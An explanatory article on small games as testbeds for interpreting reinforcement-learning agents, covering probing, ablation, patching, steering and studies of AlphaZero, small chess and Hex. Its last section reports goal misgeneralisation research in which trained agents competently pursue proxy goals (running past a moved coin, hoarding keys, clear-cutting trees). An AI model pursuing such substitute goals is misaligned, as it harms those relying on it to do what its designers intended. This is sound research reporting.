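# Small games as testbeds for interpreting reinforcement-learning agents

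## What is a small game testbed?

A small game testbed is a simple game in which researchers train an agent and then examine what it has learned. The game may be a maze, a box-pushing puzzle or chess on a smaller board. The agent is a program that observes a situation, acts, and learns to collect reward. Examining it is part of interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do.

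Most of these agents are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with thousands or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Because the weights are set by training and not by hand, a network that plays well doesn't come with an explanation of how it plays. In a small game, researchers know the exact rules and can restart play from any position, which helps them check a proposed explanation.

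### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the game returns the next observation and a number called the reward. This repeats until the game ends, and one run from start to finish is called an episode. *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) shows the whole loop in about ten lines of Python. In the paper's grid games, the default reward is zero until the agent completes its task.

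The part of the agent that turns what it observes into probabilities over actions is its policy. Training adjusts the weights so that actions which led to more reward become more probable. Since reward often comes late, the quantity that counts is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent has a slight reason to take the shorter route. The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. A network can learn to estimate this value, and many agents have two outputs, a policy and a value estimate. These are called actor-critic agents (*Beyond Games*, 2023).

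Value estimates help a reinforcement-learning agent work out which earlier action deserves the credit for a later reward. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) calls this the biggest problem facing such an agent. A chess player who loses on move 40, for example, may have made the decisive mistake on move 12.

### Agents that search

Some agents also have a model of the game, a simulator that takes a position and an action and returns the next position. They can use it to try out moves before making one. A model-free agent trains without being given a simulator or explicitly learning a separate one. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) note in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that researchers have conventionally associated planning when choosing a move with agents that have an explicit model. In their own experiments, a model-free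 agent that played a box-pushing puzzle also learned to form plans.

The usual way to search with a model is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. In each round, the program follows a promising line down the tree and adds a new position at the end. It estimates how good that position is, by playing on from it or using a value network, and passes the estimate back up to the moves that led there. The tree grows unevenly (*A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning*, 2024) because the search spends more rounds on some lines than on others. After the last round, the agent plays a move that the search has favoured.

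In a two-player game the agent also needs an opponent, and in self-play it learns by playing against itself. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, combined self-play with tree search. Its network suggests moves and estimates values, and the search improves on the suggestions. The network is then trained to match the improved suggestions and to predict the results of the finished games. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) analyses a simplified version of this loop, in which search improves the value estimates for a sample of positions, a learner is trained on the improved estimates, and the next round of search starts from that learner. The split between search and network matters for interpretability because anyone can print out the search tree and read it, but the network's contribution to the same move is a mass of numbers.

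### What makes a game small

Four types of game recur in this literature. In a gridworld, the agent moves one square at a time on a grid containing objects such as walls, keys and goals. A maze is a gridworld where the hard part is finding a way around the walls. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Reduced chess is a version of chess with a smaller board and fewer pieces.

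These are all small, but in different respects. One is the number of states, or distinct situations the game can be in. If there are few enough, a researcher can write the policy as a lookup table and, knowing the rules, calculate the best possible policy exactly, using a standard procedure that Murphy describes. This number grows quickly. Bush and colleagues used Sokoban puzzles on an 8×8 grid with four boxes. For a single layout of walls and targets, there are about 38 million ways to place four boxes and an agent on 64 squares. Walls reduce that number, but every new puzzle has a new layout.

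A game with few states can still have long episodes that require a long sequence of correct moves. The longer the sequence, the harder it is to work out which moves led to the reward.

Testbeds also differ in the form of the observation. The agent may receive the screen as pixels, in which case part of the network has to identify objects and their positions, or it may receive a symbolic description. The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied receives an 8×8×7 array of numbers, seven for each square. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents mazes as a sequence of symbols, one per cell (wall, path, start or goal), and sets the difficulty by the size of the grid. Observations can also be partial. Murphy gives the example of an agent in a maze that sees only what is in front of it. It may see the same view of a door in many different places, each requiring a different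 action, so it has to remember where it has been.

The last two items on the list are network size and the amount of training, and neither has to be small just because the board is. The network that Bush and colleagues examined has three main layers (successive stages of computation), each with 32 channels, or grid-shaped sheets of internal numbers. On an 8×8 board, its cell state (the network's running memory) holds 6,144 numbers, which is tiny compared with a modern language model. Yet training took 250 million transitions, or single steps of play.

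In *200 COP in MI* (2023), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda advised choosing games with discrete states and actions, preferably ones where the agent can choose its action from the current position alone, and training the smallest network that works. He also advised fixing the random seed so that the training run is repeatable, and saving many checkpoints, which are copies of the network from different moments in training. But he warned that an agent that only memorises a fixed series of steps is probably too simple to be interesting. He was also unsure whether the smallest networks are the easiest to interpret, since a small network may pack several concepts into the same few numbers.

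### Tools for looking inside

A network's activations are the numbers it computes internally for a given input. Researchers try to connect these activations with concepts. A concept here is a human-defined property of a position that a program can compute as a label, such as whether the king is in check.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to read a concept from a network's activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the label from the total. Bush and colleagues used probes that read the 32 activations for one square of the board and choose among five labels, which takes only 160 weights. A probe that small has little capacity to work out the concept by itself. They also trained probes on the raw observation to see how much of the concept a classifier could recover without the network's help. Barez and colleagues recommend another control,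 training the same kind of probe on random labels and measuring how far the real score exceeds the random-label score.

Unlike probing, ablation changes the network. The researcher removes part of it, or sets some activations to zero or to their average, and observes any effect on the agent's behaviour. A more selective version, amnesic probing, removes only what a probe can read. If h is the list of activations and w the probe's weights, the researcher replaces h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w, which deletes the component of h along w and keeps the rest.

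In activation patching the researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies chosen activations from one run into the other, and measures how far the output moves. Nanda recommends pairs of inputs that are nearly the same but lead the agent to different actions, because everything the two inputs share then drops out of the comparison. A common score is the recovered fraction,

(patched output − original output) / (donor output − original output),

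where the donor is the run that supplied the activations. A score near 1 means that the copied activations carried almost the whole difference between the two runs, and a score near 0 that they carried almost none of it.

Steering changes an agent's activations or weights to make it behave in a chosen way. Researchers usually add a multiple of some direction v to the activations h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. The direction can come from a probe's weights, or from subtracting the average activations in one kind of situation from the average in another.

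As described, these methods all start from a property or behaviour the researcher has already chosen. A sparse autoencoder is useful when the researcher does not know what to look for. It is a second network that rewrites the activations h as a few active features from a large dictionary. Training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where z lists how strongly each feature is active and D is the dictionary that turns features back into activations. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. A person then has to work out what each feature stands for, usually from the inputs that activate it most. Barez and colleagues report that probes and other supervised methods often detect a known concept better where labelled data exist, but that sparse autoencoders remain preferable for exploration.

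### Present, used, understood

An invented example shows how much each of these tools can establish. The agent and all the numbers below are made up.

The agent moves along a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. Every training episode starts with the agent on square 3 and a reward on one of the other squares, and ends when the agent reaches the reward. The agent observes its own square and the reward's square. Its network computes two activations, A and B, and uses them to compute a probability of stepping left. A researcher records both activations on the first move, then repeats the run with each set to zero.

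| Reward on square | A | B | Chance of stepping left | With A set to 0 | With B set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +1 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 5 | −2 | −1 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The researcher starts with a probe for the concept "reward is to the left". A probe that reads only A gets all four cases right by answering yes whenever A is positive. A probe that reads only B also gets all four right. These results show only that the information is present in both activations. They don't show that the network computed it, because a probe on the raw observation would also get all four right by checking whether the reward's square has a number below 3.

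Whether the agent uses the information is a different question, and the last two columns bear on it. Without A the agent steps left or right at random. Without B nothing changes. A patch agrees. The researcher takes the run with the reward on square 5 and copies in the value of A from the run with the reward on square 1. The chance of stepping left jumps from 0.02 to 0.98, a recovered fraction of 1. Copying B instead leaves it at 0.02, a recovered fraction of 0. Steering works too: with the reward on square 4, adding 3 to A sends the agent left, away from the reward, 98 times in 100. The agent uses A and ignores B, although the probe found the concept equally well in both. (The formula behind the table is 1/(1 + e^(−2A)), in which B does not appear.)

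An activation like B is plausible. Nanda guessed that reinforcement learning leaves many "vestigial organs" in a network, structures that were useful early in training but are now obsolete. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation* (2026) reports a related case in language models trained with reinforcement learning on a board game. Whose turn it was could still be read perfectly from the activations, but steering along the mid-layer direction associated with the turn did not by itself drive the choice of move. Patching between 100 pairs of boards that differed only in the position of one opponent piece supported the same conclusion.

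However, an ablation can leave an agent's behavior unchanged even when the ablated activation matters. Suppose another network adds its two activations together, so that the chance of stepping left is 1/(1 + e^(−2(A+B))). With the reward on square 1, that chance is 0.998. Setting A to zero lowers it to 0.88 and setting B to zero lowers it to 0.98, so the agent still prefers the correct direction in both cases. A researcher who recorded only the preferred move would conclude that neither activation matters, although the agent needs at least one of them to prefer the correct direction. Setting both to zero reveals this, because the chance falls to 0.5. Barez and colleagues give this warning about amnesic probing, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation for the same reason. The choice of metric also matters. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*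 (2026) cites work by Zhang and Nanda in which patching results varied substantially with the metric.

Suppose the researcher is satisfied that the original agent uses A. Two rules for computing A fit the table. The network might subtract the reward's square from the agent's square, or it might subtract the reward's square from 3 and ignore the agent's position. The rules give identical numbers when the agent is on square 3, so every probe, ablation and patch described above comes out the same under both. Training does not favour the better rule either. The agent always starts in the middle and the episode ends at the reward, so the agent never passes the reward, and both rules point the right way at every step.

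They differ when the researcher puts the agent on square 1 and the reward on square 2. Subtracting the reward's square from the agent's square gives −1, and the agent steps right to the reward. Subtracting it from 3 gives +1, and the agent tries to walk left into the wall 88 times in 100. Predicting which of these would happen requires understanding the computation, since knowing only that A is present and used is not enough.

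In real networks, this kind of understanding comes in degrees. Interpretability researchers use the term "circuit" for a set of connected components that carries out some behaviour. They ask whether a circuit is necessary (the behaviour suffers without it) and sufficient (the behaviour survives when only the circuit is left intact). Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour. They also caution against treating a successful steering experiment as an explanation, since adding a vector can disturb several features at once and produce the desired behaviour through an unintended mechanism.

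A researcher can test all 20 ways to put the agent and the reward on different squares of the corridor. The rule that subtracts from 3 gives the correct direction in 14 of them, the wrong direction in two, and a random direction in the four where the reward is on square 3. A single Sokoban layout has 38 million arrangements, so the researcher has to decide which ones are worth testing.

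## Why do researchers shrink the game?

The fewer situations a game can produce, the more of them a researcher can check. The corridor has only 20 situations, while in full-size chess a program would have to evaluate about 10¹²³ positions to establish the result of perfect play from the starting position, according to an estimate that Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) cite in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*. On a 4×5 board, they could build the entire tree of possible games, and they found that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

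A small game also takes less computing power, which matters to anyone without a large laboratory's hardware. But several reasons for shrinking a game would remain even if computing power were unlimited.

### What a smaller game allows

Knowing the right answer helps a researcher interpret an agent's odd habits. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied an AlphaZero-style agent for Hex. In this game, two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons, and the first to join their own two edges with an unbroken chain wins. They chose Hex because its rules are well studied, it requires a moderate amount of computation, and perfect-play baselines exist for smaller boards. Some empty cells are "dead", meaning that they cannot affect the result whichever player fills them. In a quarter of the relevant tests, the agent still played moves that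 could not affect the game at the end of training. Researchers can prove that these moves were useless, whereas in a game with less developed theory they might suspect that a very strong player had a hidden reason for them. The likely explanation is that the agent isn't penalized for a wasted move if it doesn't change the outcome.

Exact rules also let researchers label positions with code. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, define a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. Their simplest example returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. With such a function, a researcher can label 100,000 positions without consulting a chess player. In Hex, Lovering and colleagues used code to build the positions as well. They put a small pattern of pieces in different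 places on an empty board and added random enemy pieces. For the negative examples, they scattered the pattern's pieces, keeping the piece counts the same as in the positive examples.

However, a label can be unclear when the function that computes it mixes several things. McGrath and colleagues took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that scores positions with hand-written rules. Its "threats" score combines which threats exist with how much each one is worth. If a probe predicts that score badly, the network may not be computing the threats, or it may be computing them but weighting them differently.

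Patching experiments need pairs of inputs that differ in one fact, and these are easier to make in a simple world. In a gridworld, a researcher can move a key by one square without changing anything else. In chess, this is often impossible. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that stands between its own king and an attacker. Removing the queen so that the opponent can no longer capture it also puts the king in check, so the edit changes two concepts instead of one. A board with fewer pieces has fewer of these entanglements, although 4×5 chess still has some.

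The last reason is that training is easier to repeat in a small game. Researchers can save checkpoints to see when something appears during training, and train from several seeds to see whether it appears every time. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and looked at a standard opening, the Ruy Lopez, in which experts now consider two of Black's replies about equally good. Two of the networks put roughly 90 per cent of their probability on a knight move, and the other two put between 85 and 90 per cent on a pawn move. Anyone who examined only one network would have reported a strong preference, without knowing that another seed could reverse it. Few groups have the resources to train AlphaZero four times, but four is a modest number of training runs for a gridworld.

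### Nanda's case for starting small

In *200 COP in MI*, Nanda argued for studying simple networks as well as simple games. He had seen very little work that tried to reverse-engineer reinforcement-learning agents, and he expected them to be harder to understand than ordinary networks. One difficulty is that the value of an action depends on what the agent will do afterwards. The first step of a plan is only worth taking if the agent can carry out the rest, so early in training a good first step may look like a bad one. Because so much could go wrong, he thought the field would do best to start by trying to understand even one simple trained agent as deeply as possible.

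He also suggested that researchers understand the finished network before they look at its checkpoints, because they then know which behaviour to trace back through training. They can also check a rough automated measure against their careful results on the final network before relying on it for hundreds of earlier checkpoints.

But a task can be too simple. Nanda's example is CartPole, a standard exercise in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The agent observes four numbers (the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and angular speed of the pole), and a weighted sum of them is enough to decide which way to push. A researcher could explain such an agent completely without learning anything about plans or concepts, because the task needs neither. Nanda recommended choosing a task that requires some non-trivial reasoning, as Sokoban does.

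A project on a small game can still be hard. Nanda suggested training a small AlphaZero on a game like tic-tac-toe, but warned that even the training would be hard. He described his views on reinforcement learning as fairly uninformed, since his expertise was in language models. He offered no experiment comparing small agents with large ones, so his advice is best read as a sensible way to begin.

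### Human concepts in AlphaZero

The study that Nanda found most inspiring examined a large system, AlphaZero. McGrath and colleagues, whose team included the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, wanted to know whether it had developed anything like human chess concepts. AlphaZero was a good subject because it learned only from self-play, so any human concepts in its network could not have come from human games.

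They studied only the network, not the search. Its main body has 20 layers, each with 256 channels of 8×8 activations. They trained it for a million steps, adjusting the weights once per step using 4,096 positions, and saved checkpoints along the way. They used 93 concepts from Stockfish and 116 that they programmed themselves, such as forks, pins and the number of isolated pawns. They drew the positions for the probes from 100,000 human games. For most concepts, they trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others.

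They trained a separate probe for each combination of concept, layer and checkpoint. For concepts with a numerical value, the score was

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

where c is the true value, ĉ the probe's prediction and c̄ the average over all test positions. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the average scores 0. Plotting the scores by layer and training step gives what they call a what-when-where plot, because it shows what the network encodes, when in training it appears and where in the network it is.

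For many of the concepts, scores stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. In the trained network, they rose through the early layers and typically levelled off by about the tenth. Even Stockfish's total score for a position, which combines factors such as material and king safety, reached an r² above 0.75 around that layer after 64,000 steps.

McGrath and colleagues tried to predict AlphaZero's value output from the concepts alone, to see which ones went with its evaluation. When they used only the difference in piece counts, the implied worth of each piece approached the usual textbook figures after 128,000 training steps. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) gave finer timings in a peer-reviewed version, also called *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*. Material and space had a detectable influence by 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility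 became detectable only after 8,000, and their influence grew substantially from 32,000 onwards.

The agent's play changed over the same period. Its preferences among opening moves were close to uniform for the first 25,000 steps, and by 60,000 it had settled on many of the standard ones. Kramnik compared games between checkpoints before seeing any other results. He thought the network had a crude grasp of material at 16,000 steps and a solid one at 32,000. According to the 2022 version, the later network won all 100 games against the earlier one. His judgement is useful because it doesn't depend on probes and puts the change at about the same time.

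Probes did poorly on several concepts that involve pawns, such as how many stand on the same colour of square as the player's bishop. For threats and material imbalance, scores peaked in the early layers and then fell, so probing only the last layer would have missed this information. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses it for intermediate calculations and then discards it, or stores it in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

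The probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move, and were more accurate in later layers. McGrath and colleagues take this as a sign that the network computes at least one move ahead without the search. Later researchers have tested whether Leela Chess Zero, an open chess network, computes further ahead. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) looks for concepts in AlphaZero that humans don't already have.

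Outsiders could not easily check any of this. The 2022 version gives access to some of the analysis, but McGrath and colleagues write that sharing the code, weights or activations was technically infeasible at the time.

### Chess on 20 and 36 squares

A group that wanted to repeat the work could download an open-weight network such as Leela or use a smaller version of chess. Hammersborg and Strümke, at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, chose smaller chess. They wrote a chess program that accepts any board size, starting position and selection of standard pieces, and released it with their trained agents and probing code. One agent plays Silverman chess on a 4×5 board and the other plays Los Alamos chess on a 6×6 board. Both learn from self-play with tree search, as AlphaZero does.

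| | AlphaZero | 6×6 agent | 4×5 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | about 44 million (estimate) | 200,000 (400 rounds of 500) | 25,000 (100 rounds of 250) |
| Channels per layer | 256 | 64 | 32 |
| Activations per layer | 16,384 | 2,304 | 640 |
| Source of the positions for probing | human games | the agents' own games | the agents' own games |

The activation counts for the two small agents assume that each layer keeps the shape of the board. For AlphaZero, a layer's output covers all 64 squares, so the count is 8×8×256 = 16,384, the figure that McGrath and colleagues give. Hammersborg and Strümke mistakenly write that a probe on one of these layers has to handle 3×3×256 = 2,304 variables. That is the number of weights in a single filter, the small window that a convolutional layer slides across the board. By coincidence, 2,304 is the correct count for the 6×6 agent.

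The mistake understates the size of the original problem by a factor of seven, but it has little effect on the case for shrinking the game, because most of the saving came from self-play rather than probing. One AlphaZero layer over 100,000 positions produces about 1.6 billion numbers. The total for the 6×6 agent is about 0.9 billion, because Hammersborg and Strümke trained their probes on more positions. In self-play, the 6×6 agent needed about one game for every 220 that AlphaZero played, and the 4×5 agent needed one for every 1,760, with a much smaller network choosing each move.

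They probed for four concepts: whether the player has a material advantage, can capture the opponent's queen, is in check, or is in a position with a mate threat. They define the last one inconsistently. In their list of concepts it is "Checkmate is available", which suggests that the player to move can win at once, but in their captions it means that the opponent can mate the player. McGrath and colleagues' concept of the same name has the second meaning. The released code should show which definition was used, but the paper alone doesn't make clear which one the agents encoded.

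No database of human games exists for these boards, so the researchers had their checkpoints play one another, adding noise to the choice of moves for variety, and sampled a tenth of the positions at random. They repeated the process until they had 250,000 positive and 250,000 negative examples of each concept, and kept a fifth for testing.

### How the probe works

For each layer, the probe turns its weighted sum of the activations O into a number between 0 and 1 with the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Training looks for the weights w and the constant b that minimise

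(1/N) Σ (σ(w·Oᵢ + b) − Pᵢ)² + λ‖w‖₁ + λ|b|,

where Pᵢ is 1 if position i contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The first term is the average squared error over N positions. The second is the L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the weights' absolute sizes. It makes every weight cost something, so training sets most of them to exactly zero and keeps the few that help most.

Hammersborg and Strümke set the penalty coefficient λ to 0.01, which is strict if the error is an average, as in the formula that McGrath and colleagues give. A probe with all its weights at zero always outputs 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25 and no penalty. Once the weights add up to more than 25, the penalty alone exceeds 0.25, and the probe does worse than one that ignores the network. The probe may therefore miss a concept that the network spreads thinly over hundreds of activations.

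McGrath and colleagues describe how a probe can score poorly even when the network contains the information it is looking for. Suppose one channel marks the square of any queen that the player can capture. The probe needs a separate weight for each square, and a penalty on those weights may lead it to keep only the ones for squares where captures are common and get the rest wrong. So although a high score is good evidence that a simple linear reading exists, a low score has several possible explanations.

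The score itself corrects for guessing. Half the positions are positive, so a coin toss is right half the time. If a is the fraction of test positions that the probe classifies correctly, the corrected score is

2a − 1,

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. A probe that is right 90 per cent of the time scores 0.8. The formula that Hammersborg and Strümke print is different. It adds up the differences between prediction and label where it should count the correct answers, so a perfect probe would get −1. Their description, accuracy corrected for random guessing, makes the intended quantity clear.

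### What the small agents encoded

In the 4×5 agent, material advantage appeared first. The threat to the opponent's queen became readable after about 30 rounds of self-play, and the mate threat after about 50. Hammersborg and Strümke explain the order by what helps a beginner. An agent that moves almost at random wins by accident, and it does so more often when it has more pieces, especially a queen, which controls the most squares. Learning to recognise a mating attack becomes useful later. Material also appeared early in AlphaZero, so at least the start of the order seems to be the same on the full-size board.

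They report that the 4×5 curves flatten after about 100 rounds, whether or not training continues. Since they also give 100 rounds as the length of the whole training run, it is hard to tell how much of the plateau they observed. By then the agent was drawing almost all its games against itself, which fits the game's solution, and they interpret this as ideal play. The draws don't prove it, because two copies of the same agent may share a blind spot that neither exploits. Since the full game tree is available, a stricter test would compare the agent's moves with the correct ones in a large sample of positions.

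Hammersborg and Strümke expected the network to encode check clearly, because a player in check must deal with it immediately. But in the 4×5 agent, the signal for check stayed weak throughout training, although the agent apparently played perfectly. In the 6×6 agent, it also began weak but kept growing. They think the most likely reason is that the ratio of legal to illegal moves is much smaller on the 4×5 board, but they did not test this.

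Other explanations are at least as plausible. The two agents differ in more than the board. The larger one has twice as many channels, played eight times as many games, and has skip connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. Any of these differences could have strengthened the signal. The search may also make the concept less necessary, because a chess program generates legal moves from the rules, so the network guiding it does not have to detect check. The L1 penalty may also hide an existing representation. Training the 6×6 design on the 4×5 board would separate the effect of the board from that of the network, and would take little compute at 25,000 games a run.

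In the 6×6 agent, the queen threat was most readable near the input and check near the output. Hammersborg and Strümke reason that check belongs near the output because it limits the next move, and that the queen threat belongs near the input because it is abstract. Their explanation for check is consistent with the Hex results, where Lovering and colleagues found that patterns which could win at once were most readable in the final layers and longer-term patterns in the middle. Their explanation for the queen threat is less convincing. A player can also capture a queen on the next move, so the reasoning they used for check would have explained a queen threat near the output equally well.

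### Why an untrained network matters

For anyone planning a similar study, the most useful result is that probes could detect material advantage and the mate threat in the 6×6 agent's network even before training, when its weights were random.

Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this to the network's size and its skip connections. Skip connections carry information forward, so much of the original board survives even when the layers compute nothing useful. A probe deep inside the network can then detect the pieces almost as directly as it could from the input, and comparing the two sides' pieces takes only a weighted sum. The 4×5 agent has no skip connections, and its material signal emerged during training.

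A mate threat is harder to explain this way, since a simple sum over pieces can't identify a checkmate. The probe may have relied on material instead. In games between agents of very different strengths, mate threats probably occur most often when one side is far ahead, so a probe that measures material would also predict mate threats fairly well. Pairing positive and negative examples that have equal material would remove this problem, but balancing the number of each doesn't.

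A probe's final score doesn't by itself measure what the agent learned. If a probe scored 0.6 on the untrained network and 0.7 on the trained one, training would account for only the last 0.1. Hammersborg and Strümke tested their probes with random labels and got scores of about zero in every layer. This shows that the probes were not memorising arbitrary labels, but it doesn't show whether a real concept was readable before training.

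In the 2022 version, McGrath and colleagues point out that a what-when-where plot includes both necessary comparisons. Layer zero shows what a probe can read from the raw input, and step zero shows what it can read from a network with random weights. Their results for material also differed. Probes could read each side's piece count everywhere, including in the input, but the difference between the two sides became predictable only with training. An untrained baseline from one network therefore can't replace running the same comparison on another.

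### Does the agent use the concept?

Even if a concept passes every control, so that training clearly made it easier to read, it may play no part in the choice of move, like activation B in the corridor. Hammersborg and Strümke acknowledge that they could not guarantee their agents connected material advantage with winning, as human players do. They ran no ablation, patching or steering experiment. Their study also can't distinguish a network that encodes a concept from one that encodes something that usually accompanies it, a problem McGrath and colleagues raise about their own probes.

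Lovering and colleagues also tested how a Hex agent behaved. One of their concepts is the bridge, two pieces separated by two empty cells, either of which would connect them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other. To test whether the agent could use a bridge, they built boards where completing it would win the game and failing to complete it would lose. They then filled one of the two cells for the opponent and recorded the agent's reply. They built 100 such boards for each concept and ran the agent from 21 checkpoints. All their experiments took about 24 hours of GPU time, using an agent that another researcher had already trained.

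By the end of training, the agent could use all the connecting patterns to win. Its behaviour with search began to improve before the probe results did. Lovering and colleagues conclude that a concept seems to appear first in the search's choices, and that the network learns it later as it is trained to match those choices. If the same is true of small chess, the 4×5 agent could handle check well with very little sign of the concept in its network.

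These tests have a weakness too. On every board that tested a connecting pattern, the opponent was about to complete a winning chain, so an agent could pass by learning to block such chains without recognising a bridge. Lovering and colleagues note that scores differed somewhat between concepts, which suggests that the particular pattern mattered. But they did not show that the agent makes the corresponding mistake on boards where the network fails to recognise a concept.

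## Can a small world reveal an agent's goal?

Reward determines which behaviour training strengthens, but not what the agent will pursue in situations it never met in training. Two different goals can earn the same reward throughout training, like the two rules in the corridor example. If a coin always lies at the right-hand end of a level, an agent that goes for the coin and an agent that goes right collect the same reward.

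In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents in situations like this and then moved the object. They call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent collects little reward in a new situation because it competently pursues something else. An agent that gets stuck or moves at random also collects little reward, but because it lacks skill. They argue that the competent agent is more dangerous, since it can use its skills to reach very bad outcomes.

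### Moving the object

The experiments used modified games from Procgen, a collection of simple arcade games that generate new levels automatically. The agents received the screen's pixels as input. Each training run normally covered 100,000 levels and 200 million steps, and took about 30 hours on one GPU.

In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it and continued to the end of the level.

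An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes hit it by accident. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. The trained agent missed the real coin somewhat less often than an agent would miss an invisible one, so the coin may have had a small influence. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), made a cruder comparison, with an agent that picks at random between different ways of moving right. The trained agent did only 3.63 per cent better, and the paper suggests that avoiding monsters and lava could explain even this difference.

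Putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The variety of the other levels hadn't been enough, because the coin was always in the same place. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers a different remedy, training the agent to minimise its largest regret, which is the gap between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. An agent that always heads for one corner has a large regret on any level where the reward is elsewhere, so this training gives such levels more weight, even if they are rare. The paper tests the idea in a rebuilt maze game, where the best possible return is easy to calculate because the best policy follows a shortest path.

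The CoinRun results could also mean that the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level, not just going right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Yet the network's value estimate was highest just before the wall, and seeing a coin made no discernible difference to that estimate. The network's choice of actions and its value estimate apparently relied on different substitutes for the coin, so it is hard to say what the agent's goal was.

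In the first maze experiment, a mouse was trained to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top-right corner. When the cheese was then placed somewhere else, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. Other agents were trained with the cheese placed at random within a larger region around the corner. The larger the region, the better the agents did when the cheese could be anywhere, but location still influenced them until the region was quite large.

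A second maze experiment separated colour from shape. The agent learned to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. That choice is a mistake only if the designer wanted lines, which nothing in the training levels indicated. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeated the test in 5×5 mazes without dead ends and plotted the agents' preferences separately from their capabilities. Even a random agent usually reaches one of the objects in these mazes, so reaching an object is weak evidence of skill.

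The substitute goal doesn't have to match the reward perfectly. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys limited the reward. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys in the on-screen inventory.

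### The same failure in a gridworld

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) showed that this problem can arise even when no one moves an object. In their Monster Gridworld, the agent gains 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. After the monsters were gone, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps.

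In Tree Gridworld, the agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. While the agent was bad at chopping, any improvement earned more reward, so its experience was consistent with both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Once it became skilled, it cut down almost all the trees and earned close to nothing for a long time before learning to leave some standing.

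### When does behaviour count as pursuing a goal?

Langosco and colleagues propose a test that compares two explanations of an agent's path τ. One is that the agent is pursuing some reward R, and the other is that it is following a fixed rule d that links observations to actions:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over candidate rewards

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over candidate rules

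η is the weight given to each candidate in advance. If the first number is larger, the path looks goal-directed. One test used a 20×20 grid, with one candidate reward for each accessible square, and a path that led to the goal's old position. The path's negative log-probability was 14.1 under the goal explanation and 30 under the fixed-rule explanation. A lower value means a better fit, so the test classified the path as goal-directed with a probability of 0.9999. A path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route scored 72 under the goal explanation and 69 under the fixed-rule explanation, which gave it a 0.07 probability of being goal-directed.

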